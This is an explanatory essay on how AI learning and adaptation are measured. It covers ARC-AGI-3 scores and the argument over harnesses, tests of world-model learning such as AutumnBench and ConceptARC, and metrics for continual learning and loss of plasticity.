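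The foundation released its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, again with a provider adapter. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

| Model | Date of first result (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
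| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from the foundation's running list, which doesn't name the harness. It is very unlikely to be the standard harness, since Fable scored 81.2% with that one. If the two scores do come from different harnesses, Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with one and trails it by about two with the other.

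Only a few models have scored high on ARC-AGI-3 so far. Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, consists of static puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few examples. Models with similar scores on those puzzles can score very differently on ARC-AGI-3's games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on the puzzles and 72.4% on the games, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% on the puzzles and 0.4% on the games. Differences in harness may explain some of this, but gaps this large suggest that finding a rule in examples someone else has chosen is quite a different skill from finding out how a game works by playing it.

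The competition tests something different, because entries must run offline on modest hardware, which rules out the leading commercial models. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, Faisal reports, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. In June, ARC Prize had announced that the same team won an interim prize with "The Duck", a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It uses an open model that Frieder compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files, which it can consult after the early moves have dropped out of the model's context. The model does not train on the test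 games, so everything it learns about them is in those files or its current context. Frieder found no single component that accounted for the score.

### The argument over harnesses

At the launch, the foundation decided that official scores would involve no harness. Software still showed the model the grid with a short prompt, carried out the last action in the model's reply and showed it the next grid. The prompt stated that the model was playing a game and should win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. It did not explain what winning involved.

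The foundation had two main reasons. It wanted to test a model as it would a person who had never heard of the games, and to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who build software around it. To show how much such software can inflate a score, the foundation released a harness that replays recorded human games and gets 100% on the public set. General-purpose tools scored far lower in the spring. In May, ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* listed 5.2% on the public games for OpenClaw, an agent harness that the foundation had adapted to the games and given a memory and the ability to run code.

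The foundation's other evidence came from hired researchers, who built harnesses around three public games without access to the rest. A group at Duke University let the model search its own history of moves with Python code, because a plain record of 64-by-64 grids soon fills a model's working memory. With this harness, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed. The foundation then tried the harness with Opus 4.6 on the other public games. It raised the score on one game from 0.0% to 97.1% and made no difference on another. The foundation concluded that a harness that works on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

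The example does not support that conclusion very well because, according to the paper, neither of those two games was among the three that the researchers had worked with. The harness did very well on at least one game its builders had not targeted, so it did transfer, though inconsistently. The example better supports the foundation's other conclusion, that the model could read the grids well enough and was failing for some other reason.

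OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled an old conjecture in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, scored only 7.8%. The company's own explanation, published in July as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), attributes the low score to two features of the official set-up. The first is that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

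Second, the software dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI says grids make up nearly all of the text, so the record held about 40 grids at most. A game has six or more levels, and by the later ones the model could no longer see the moves from which it had learned the rules.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with "compaction", in which the model summarises older material before that material disappears. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

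OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result and ran the test itself. But it compared the same model on the same games, and it already used both settings in its own products. Neither setting is specific to puzzle games. Chollet largely accepted this point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he replied that harnesses containing knowledge of the benchmark remain off limits, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable. He granted that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, which he could accept if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

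(The headline comparison was shaky, incidentally. Sol's 38.3% is for the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% for the semi-private ones. The foundation's launch paper describes the public games as easier, and its current testing policy describes them as harder.)

A much larger jump came from a harness built for these games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the harness, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model first decide which patches of colour are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened in the game, and uses the program to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program.

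GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the 25 public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the official software and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. The 95.35% is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with the model on a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Anyone designing a harness also had access to the public games. Even so, rerunning some games can't plausibly explain the 57-point gain over OpenAI's result. Sol evidently had most of the abilities the games require, but didn't organise its work in this way unless the software made it.

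In September the foundation settled on reporting two scores, one from each of two test harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it keep notes, while the provider adapter uses whatever memory features the company has designed for its models. ARC Prize labels and reports the results separately because, according to its testing policy, the two harnesses measure different things.

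### What is "the system"?

Experiments have largely settled the factual part of this dispute by showing that memory makes an enormous difference to how well a model plays. The remaining question is what the test measures.

One answer is that the system is the model alone. On this view, a tester should give every model the same plain interface, which makes comparisons between companies easier. This also tests a useful skill, because a model that can keep only notes has to decide what is worth writing down. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% this way, which shows that a model can learn most of the games under these conditions. If a model fails because it keeps poor notes, a defender of this view can reasonably count that as a weakness of the model.

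The other answer is that the system is whatever a customer would use, including its memory. No interface is really neutral, because a model that has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning is at a disadvantage when the software deletes it. The human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next and didn't have to carry on from a few notes. If the aim is to compare a machine with a person who has had no special preparation, the provider adapter is the fairer condition.

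The second answer seems more convincing for measuring human-like intelligence, because people also learn partly by remembering what they have just worked out. But it needs a limit, or the harness that replays human games would count as having learned them. Chollet's limit, which excludes anything made for the benchmark, handles the extreme cases. It is harder to apply to Schema, which Zeng and colleagues built for ARC-AGI-3 but whose central idea, writing down a theory and testing it, is very general.

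The foundation predicted in its launch paper that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the models. It gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models and later became part of how OpenAI trained them. Something similar seems to have happened with ARC-AGI-3 within months. GPT-6 Astra, without Schema, represented the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. In December, Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke harness, and her co-authors won first place in the competition's paper track for giving a model its full history and letting it search that history with code.

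Better models also raised scores without the provider adapter. Under the foundation's minimal software, the best result rose from 0.5% in March to 7.8% and then 30.2% in July, 62.7% in September and 81.2% in the December results. The software changed slightly over that time. For instance, after testing Opus 4.8, the foundation reworded the prompt to invite models to carry information forward. That may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain the full gain of about 80 points.

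### What counting actions leaves out

Counting actions is a sensible way to measure how much experience a learner needs, and it penalizes blind search. But it leaves out several other resources that learning uses.

The most obvious thing the score leaves out is thinking. The game does not advance until the system moves, so a system can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score. A system that has written the rules as a program can also try thousands of moves inside that program, and none of them count. People plan in their heads too, so this is not cheating, but people in the foundation's tests had about 20 minutes per game, while the score ignores how long a machine took. Chollet's formula also leaves out thinking time.

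As OpenAI points out, the software also gives models no information about how the foundation will score them, including that it counts their moves. A model that makes a few extra moves to confirm a rule therefore loses marks, even though those moves are sensible given the information it has.

The foundation publishes the cost of each run next to its score but doesn't factor it into the score. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $13 to $21 per game.

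The costs for different amounts of reasoning are surprising. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 on its medium setting, and 62.7% for $26,098 on its highest. More reasoning made the run cheaper, because the model took fewer actions and the foundation had fewer replies to pay for. With the provider adapter, the same four settings all scored between 98.4% and 99.9%. Since the foundation runs each test only once, differences of a point or so could easily be chance. (All these runs cost more than the limit of $10,000 in the foundation's own policy.)

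The test involves almost no perception. A person immediately sees shapes in a coloured picture, while a model receives the grid as text and has to work out which of 4,096 symbols belong together. That part is harder for the model, but it also gets exact coordinates, with no blur, shadow or clutter. The designers kept perception to a minimum so that the difficulty would lie in the reasoning. A high score is therefore no evidence that a system could learn a new task from a camera image, or one where the world keeps moving while it thinks.

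The count also combines the moves spent learning the rules with the moves spent using them. Suppose a level takes 20 moves for someone who knows the rules, and an agent finishes it in 30. The agent may have spent ten moves on experiments and then played perfectly, or guessed the rules at once and then planned badly. The foundation estimates the fewest moves a player who already understands a game would need, so it could separate learning from planning at least roughly, but the official score doesn't.

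### Reading a score of 100%

According to the launch paper, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human action efficiency on games it is seeing for the first time, averaged over all the private games. GPT-6.2 Astra has met this standard on the semi-private games when it can use its own memory. GPT-6 Astra, in its highest-effort run with the adapter, averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

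The best current systems need less practice than people in these games. This is a major result because a common criticism of machine learning has been that machines need far more practice than people, as older game-playing programs did. The results also count against the launch paper's claim that a model's reasoning works only in areas where it has a lot of knowledge, because the designers made the games so that knowledge would be of little use.

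The claim could still hold if AI companies trained their models on large numbers of similar games, because the test games would then no longer be unfamiliar in the relevant sense. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. It says that official scores should discount such preparation "to the extent possible", but outsiders can't see what a company trains on. Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorising their solutions, but not from practising on many games of the same type. It is hard to tell from the public evidence how much of the rise from 0.5% to 100%, if any, came from such practice.

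OpenAI promoted the 99.9% heavily, and its *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation was more careful and published the 62.7% on the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. According to Buntz, it also noted that saturating the benchmark does not prove a system is AGI, because the games are bounded and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can trust a single clean experiment. One trial proves much less in most human situations, where the other people involved may behave differently the second time.

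Scores this high also stop being useful for measuring progress. Because a level earns at most 1.15 and a game at most 100%, a system that needs half as many actions as people gets the same score as one that needs only slightly fewer. The foundation is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4.

Other tests suggest that coping with new problems takes more than learning small games quickly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included both models named in the title, which have nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. This shows that whatever ARC-AGI-3 measures is not enough for such work, but real work differs from these games in so many ways that the comparison can't show which missing ability caused the failures.

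It is also unclear how well the models understand the games they win. The foundation describes Astra's written rules as "compact symbolic world models", and it would be hard to play this efficiently with rules that were badly wrong. But efficient play is only indirect evidence of understanding, because a rule that is false in situations that don't arise in the level can earn the same score as a correct one.

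## Testing whether a system has learned the rules

Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game in 37 actions with a false theory of how the game worked. According to its written reasoning, a click teleported its character. The first level was forgiving enough to win with this theory, but the second required matching and pushing shapes. Opus extended its theory to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* traces this failure by comparing the model's reasoning with a correct strategy for the game.

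A player can also win by trying things until something works. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a program with no memory that pressed keys and clicked at random in 43 small grid worlds. Within 1,000 steps, it reached the goal 40% of the time on average, and every time in nine of the worlds. Counting actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, penalizes this kind of random play, but not a player that happens to win quickly with a false theory of the rules.

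### Novel games

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing systems with novel games, which require them to build a new world model. In these games, the rules, the properties of objects or the goal are hidden at first or change during play. Under the paper's definition, a familiar game with a new level or different colours or speeds is not novel.

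They also require that ordinary people find the games intuitive and learnable, because designers could otherwise invent endless arbitrary rules that have nothing to do with human adaptability. The collection must be diverse, with some games about physics or space and others about what another player believes or wants. Some should come without instructions, and others with a tutorial or a character who demonstrates what to do.

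Ying and colleagues describe learning a game as a calculation with probabilities:

P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × …

Here e is what the player has observed, and Ω₁ is a possible model of this particular game. Ω₂ and the levels above it are more general beliefs, for instance about how solid objects behave, and Ω is all the levels together. Under this formula, a model becomes more plausible if it predicted the observations well and fits the player's general beliefs. A player with good general beliefs can therefore learn a game from very few observations.

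The formula also explains why a win can teach a player little. If two models both predict the win, winning doesn't change their relative plausibility. To tell them apart, the player has to try something for which they predict different outcomes.

Ying and colleagues suggest three ways to follow this process:

- Testers can limit the number of attempts and see how well a system does, or count how many games it needs to reach the average human level.
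- They can look at how it explores. In a study that Ying and colleagues use as an example, people concentrated on the parts of a game that could reveal its rules, while a standard deep reinforcement learning method wandered all over the screen.
- They can examine the world model itself. This is easy if the system writes its model as a program. With a neural network, testers can check whether its internal activity encodes facts about the game, or ask a language model questions about the rules.

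Counting attempts has the same weakness as counting actions. The other two methods test the world model more directly but are much harder to quantify, and Ying and colleagues list measuring the quality of an internal model as an open problem. They also accept that a system might adapt quickly without a structured world model, by generalizing from patterns in huge amounts of training data. It would be strange to fail such a system for lacking a structured world model if it could answer any question about a game it had just explored.

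### Exploring first and answering questions later

Warrier and colleagues' procedure, WorldTest, evaluates a system without looking inside it. In the first phase, the system explores an environment without a goal or reward. It can restart the environment at any time and chooses when to stop exploring. The tester tells it what type of test will follow but not the details. In the second phase, the tester gives it a task in a modified version of the environment and scores only what it does there. Because exploration has no reward, a system can't get through the first phase by finding a lucky shortcut.

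The tasks are meant to depend on how the whole environment works. One example is determining whether one situation can ever lead to another, which usually requires more than a recording of a single game.

AutumnBench is a benchmark that applies this procedure to the 43 grid worlds. Most have 16 by 16 cells, and they include board games, plant growth and the building of sandcastles. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each world comes with three tests, which makes 129 in total:

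- **Hidden frames.** The player steps through a recording in which a mask covers part of the later pictures, and chooses which of six images belongs under the mask at the end.
- **Planning.** The player gets a target picture for part of the grid and has to bring it about, without being able to restart.
- **Changed rules.** One rule changes while the player is acting, and the player has to report the first step at which the change shows.

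Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and originally tested five models. In 2026 they added Claude Opus 4.6. The human score was 90.2%, and the models did far worse:

| System | Overall | Hidden frames | Planning | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 55.8% | 19.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
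| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 20.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 7.7% |
| Random choices | – | 16.7% | 39.9% | – |

The human score overstates how well people typically did. Twenty people attempted each problem, while each model had a single attempt. Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile human result, reasoning that many online participants don't try very hard. Answers on the first two tests are marked either right or wrong, so if only five of the 20 people solved a problem, the human score for it was 100%.

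The planning column is also odd, because random play beat all five original models. The random program could continue for 1,000 steps, probably far more than the models took, so the planning test partly measures persistence.

In the test of changed rules, reporting the change before it happens scores zero, and reporting it late gets partial credit. The scoring formula gives about 0.71 to a player who names a step twice as far into the game as the correct one, and about 0.2 even to an extremely late answer. Random play triggered the change within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases, so a program that played at random and always named the last step would average at least 0.16. Three of the six models scored less than that. They must have scored zero on many of the problems, either because they reported the change before it happened or because they never gave a valid answer.

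A system that has learned the rules can still score low. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the true rules of every world, and it scored below people on all three tests. For planning, it searched at most ten moves ahead. AutumnBench requires a system to know the rules and also to work out what to do with them, which is a separate ability.

The records of how people and models explored are more informative than the scores. People restarted every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted 31 of the 43. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter does to test the effect of one change. The models did this much less. People also triggered 92.5% of the rules in a world's program while exploring, compared with 69% to 83% for the original models. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more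 of the rules, although the correlations were modest (0.29 to 0.40).

In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet misread one of the worlds where things move by themselves and partly at random. It pressed the right arrow, saw a blue cell move left, and concluded that the arrow keys worked in reverse. Waiting for a turn would have exposed the mistake, but the model's notes from the exploration phase don't mention any turn on which it waited. In the test phase, it saw the cell move although nobody had pressed a key.

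These results are weak evidence about the best models of December 2026, because ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen enormously since Opus 4.6 and AutumnBench scores may well have risen too.

### Many versions of one idea

Testers can also expose shortcuts by posing the same idea in many forms. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) describes a program that had come second in a competition on Chollet's original ARC puzzles. The program solved one of those puzzles, in which every object moves to a red boundary, but scored only 8% on new puzzles about boundaries, compared with 19% on the competition's test set. There were few new puzzles, so the 8% is only an illustration.

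*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) systematically tests whether a solver has learned a concept by using it in several different puzzles. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles for each concept and three test grids per puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape, and in another, only the lines with the same orientation. In a third, the solver copies both halves of a grid if they are identical, and only the left half if they aren't. A trick might solve one of these puzzles, but it is hard to think of a trick that would solve all of them. People got between 83% and 97% of the test grids right, depending on the concept, and GPT-4 got between 3% and 33%.

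Models have since caught up with people on accuracy. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave people and models one attempt at each grid. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right when given the grids as text, and people got 73%. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule they had found, and checked whether it was the one the designers intended.

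The models often used a rule other than the intended one. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, and the resulting answer was wrong. In another puzzle, the solver has to give the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer by listing the colour numbers that appeared least often and picking the second smallest.

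The best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. When the puzzles were given as pictures instead of text, accuracy understated the models' grasp of the rules rather than overstating it. o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right, or 29.2% when it could run code, but a substantial share of the models' rules were the intended ones. The models had often worked out the rule but failed to produce the correct grid.

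The rule a model states may not be the one it used to reach its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the submitted grid in over 90% of the cases they checked, which makes stated rules reasonable evidence of the model's method. An unintended rule still fits every example the model saw, so it isn't exactly a mistake. A tester can find out whether it matters by changing the task, for example by renumbering the colours. This may change the answer of a solver that sorts by colour number, but it will not affect one that looks for the top and bottom objects.

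### Changing the task or the evidence

Kim and Kim turn this kind of check into a general method. They distinguish two abilities. Across-task adaptivity is the ability to carry an idea over to new problems or combine it with other ideas. Within-task adaptivity is the ability to revise a hypothesis in response to new evidence. A system can have one without the other, so they want testers to report the two separately.

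B(τ, E; q) denotes a system's behaviour on task τ, given the evidence so far, E, and a budget q, such as the number of attempts or the amount of computation. To test transfer, the tester changes τ and keeps q fixed. Before looking at the results, the tester writes down whether and how behaviour should change. To test revision, the tester changes E partway through and records the system's plan or hypothesis before and after the change, as well as what it does next.

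Three properties make the evidence stronger. The first is relevance, meaning the system responds to changes that matter and ignores the others. Warrier and colleagues saw models fail at this. The models detected that the test contradicted a rule they had inferred, but still answered according to that rule.

The second is specificity, which means that the system revises only the part of its thinking that the evidence bears on. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that failed to do this in a game about combining ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, the agent's software added an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

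The third property is consistency. Similar changes should produce similar responses each time, because a single sensible revision could be luck.

Suppose a player has a key and has to leave a room with four doors: red, blue, green and yellow. The key opens only the red door. Three systems have practised in many such rooms and now always get out. The first has learned the rule. The second has memorized which door opened in each room, and in a new room it chooses the door that opened in the most similar earlier room. The third tries doors at random until one opens.

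The tester now makes three changes. First, the tester repaints the walls, the floor and the key. Second, the tester shows the key opening a blue door and no longer opening a red one, then returns the player to a familiar room. Third, under the original rule, the player finds a red door with a white frame, and the key doesn't open it.

| Change | Learned the rule | Memorized the rooms | Merely retries |
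|---|---|---|---|
| New paint on the walls, floor and key | Goes to the red door | Finds no exact match, so may pick any door | Picks a door at random |
| Key now opens blue doors | Goes to the blue door | Recognises the room and goes to the red door | Picks a door at random |
| A framed red door stays shut | Avoids framed doors but still chooses plain red ones | Chooses as before | Tries another door, as after any failure |

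With four attempts per room, the system that retries always gets out, so it succeeds as often as the system that learned the rule. With two attempts, the retrying system gets out half the time, and with one attempt, a quarter of the time.

Kim and Kim would have the tester save the game just before the framed door and continue from there in four ways. In one copy, the framed door stays shut. In another, a plain red door opens, which confirms what the player already thought. In the third, something irrelevant happens, such as a lamp going out. In the fourth, nothing happens. All four copies then enter a room that has both a framed door and a plain red door. If only the first copy avoids the framed door, the counterexample was probably the reason. If all four avoid it, the reason was something else. If the first copy gives up on red doors altogether, it has reacted to the evidence but drawn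 too broad a conclusion.

In this example, a door's colour determines whether it opens, so repainting the doors is more than a superficial change. If the tester paints the red door blue and the key still opens it, the rule has changed, and a system that learned the original rule will fail. Kim and Kim warn against this kind of recolouring. Making only one superficial change may also fail to reveal a shortcut. A system that had memorized the doors' positions would still succeed if only the wallpaper changed, so the tester should move the doors too.

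Kim and Kim have not yet tried their method on models. The closest results come from Li and colleagues, who wrote 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. For ten of the games, they compared how quickly agents improved when replaying the same version and when the characters, objects or layout changed but the rule did not.

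Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 points per round when the version stayed the same and 2.2 when it changed. Claude Opus 5 gained 4.1 and 3.5 points under the same two conditions. A test without the changes would have made Sonnet look like the faster learner, even though much of what it learned applied only to one version. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet started over with each one. Other agents kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed.

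A system that understands a game in the first round can have a low rate of improvement because it has little left to gain. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster when the versions changed (3.6) than when they stayed the same (3.2), but this may be chance, since Li and colleagues planned only three trials per game. They also kept the rules the same, so the comparison can show whether agents carry knowledge over, but not whether they discard knowledge that no longer applies.

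### What behaviour can show

One objection is that these tests don't reveal what goes on inside a system. In principle, someone could build a huge collection of special cases that passes every variation a tester thinks of. Kim and Kim agree that different mechanisms can produce the same responses. They claim only that controlled changes are better evidence of transfer and revision than a single success. That is enough for many purposes. For example, someone who wants to use a system in a changing workplace mostly needs to know how it will respond to changes. The objection still applies to changes nobody has tested, because the user has to assume that the pattern continues.

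The objection that clean changes are difficult to design is harder to answer. A change meant to be superficial can make a task harder or give away a clue, and a change of rule can alter several things at once. Another difficulty is that the right response depends on how the tester describes the rule. Kim and Kim compare three ARC puzzles in which coloured cells drop down the grid. The second adds a grey background, which they treat as superficial. In the third, connected cells drop together as one object, which they count as a different rule. But a solver that had learned "things fall" might not distinguish between the three.

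Kim and Kim recommend changing as little as possible, using several variants, and checking whether the same change has an effect in a task where it shouldn't matter. They accept that this reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

A tester can most easily change a single rule in worlds like AutumnBench's, where the rules are a short program and one line can be rewritten. An office or a family has no such program, so a tester can rarely be sure of having changed only one thing.

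## Learning in an environment that changes

ARC-AGI-3 and similar tests measure how well a system learns one game at a time. People also have to learn new things without forgetting old ones, and notice when something they know is no longer true. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues object in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that most proposed tests of intelligence measure a system at a single point in time, even though adaptive systems are distinctive because they change. They want testers to measure how fast a system learns, how much it retains, how well it transfers knowledge, and how much new learning interferes with old.

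Continual learning means learning a series of things without losing the earlier ones. Researchers usually test it by giving a system a sequence of tasks. In a largely separate line of work, testers wait until a system has learned a task, change the environment without warning, and observe how it responds. Recent tests of language-model agents use elements of both approaches.

### Learning tasks in sequence

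Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced a simple way of keeping score that many researchers still use. A system learns T tasks one after another. After each one, the tester measures its performance on all T tasks, including those it hasn't reached yet. R(i, j) is the score on task j after the system has learned task i. Here is an example with three tasks:

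| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After learning task 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After learning task 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| After learning task 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Each column shows the system's scores on one task over time. The system learned task 1 well, then lost nearly half of its score on that task while learning the other two.

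Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. For every task except the last, the tester takes the final score and subtracts the score right after the system learned that task:

backward transfer = average over i = 1 … T−1 of [R(T, i) − R(i, i)]

In the example, this is the average of 0.5 − 0.9 and 0.7 − 0.8, or −0.25. A large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting.

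Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on tasks the system hasn't reached. If b(i) is the score of an untrained system on task i, then:

forward transfer = average over i = 2 … T of [R(i−1, i) − b(i)]

In the example this is the average of 0.2 − 0.1 and 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.15. Learning the earlier tasks gave the system a small head start on each new one.

The tester has to keep the system from learning from the tests. With a neural network, that means freezing the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With an agent that keeps notes, the tester also has to restore the notes afterwards.

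Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tried this on 20 tasks that used the same handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle in each task. An ordinary network that learned the tasks in sequence ended with an average accuracy of 53%. The same kind of network reached 83% when it trained on the images from all the tasks shuffled together, so the order of the data alone accounted for the 30-point difference.

The network's backward transfer was −0.08 when it saw each image once and −0.40 when it went over each task's images five times. These averages imply that its accuracy right after learning a task rose from about 61% to about 81%. With five passes, it scored much worse on forgetting but had also learned much more. Separate small networks, one for each task, forgot nothing and averaged 56% accuracy. Backward transfer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the system learned each task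 to begin with.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines in 2018 that tried to cover more of this. Five research groups built learning systems for household robots, drones, simulated driving, exploration and the strategy game StarCraft II. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, describe the five metrics that the programme applied to all of them:

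- **Performance maintenance** compares later scores on a task with the score when the system first learned it. A negative value means forgetting.
- **Forward transfer** is the score on a task the system hasn't learned yet, after it has learned another task, divided by its score before.
- **Backward transfer** is the same ratio for a task that the system already knew.
- **Relative performance** compares the system with a "single-task expert", which has had a similar amount of practice on one task and has learned nothing else.
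- **Sample efficiency** compares how quickly the system and the expert improve, and the level they reach.

For the four ratios, a value above 1 counts as lifelong learning. Of the 18 configurations the groups tested, 13 met the threshold for forward transfer, but only 3 met the one for performance maintenance. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the maintenance standard is strict, because any forgetting counts as a failure.

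An experiment with one of the driving systems shows why the metrics were not combined into a single score. Its developers reduced the setting for how strongly the system protected old knowledge to a tenth of the normal value. Relative performance improved from 1.57 to 2.07, but sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23. Performance maintenance also seemed to improve, from −2.73 to 0.26, although this could be chance (p = 0.055). The developers had expected the system to remember more with weaker protection, because the tasks came in short blocks that returned several times, and strong protection would preserve skills that the system had only half learned.

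Baker and colleagues also tried to measure recovery by counting how much practice a system needed to regain its old level after a drop, then checking whether this number shrank over the system's lifetime. They gave up on the metric because some systems never regained their old level, and because the scores were often too noisy to tell whether a system had recovered.

### Losing the ability to learn

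Both of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's transfer formulas leave out the score on the last task after training on it. If the system in the example had reached only 0.5 on task 3 instead of 0.9, its backward and forward transfer would not change. Its average final score would fall from 0.7 to 0.57, but a tester might attribute the drop to task 3 being hard. A system that learns each new task a little less well than the one before can even score better on backward transfer, since it has less to forget.

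Neural networks do deteriorate in this way. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) made a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to a new pair. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, so any decline had to come from the network. Networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler kind of model, or worse.

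Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, it affects the learning of new material, so a system could lose plasticity while retaining everything it had already learned. Performance often rose over the first tasks before it fell, so a short test could have shown steady improvement.

In another experiment, the task got harder over time. A network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Even a perfect learner's accuracy would fall as the number grew, so the researchers compared the network at each stage with a new one trained from scratch on the same objects. The experienced network was more accurate at first, so its earlier learning helped. After 40 kinds of object it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's. Like the DARPA programme's comparison with a single-task expert, this comparison reveals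 a loss that the transfer averages can hide.

The most dramatic case was a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps. A standard reinforcement learning method did well until the first change, then got steadily worse. Its performance also collapsed when the friction never changed, so continued training can degrade performance even in a constant environment.

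Loss of plasticity can be avoided. In the picture experiments, the networks kept learning if a small fraction of their least-used units were constantly reset to random values. Nobody knows how far the findings apply to large language models. Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before release, and Dohare and colleagues judged that a systematic study of such models would have cost too much.

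### Changes that nobody announces

A sequence of tasks tests whether a system can add to what it knows. DARPA ran another programme, SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), to test whether a system can cope when its knowledge becomes wrong. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), the programme's purpose was to create systems that act appropriately in novel situations, with military uses in mind.

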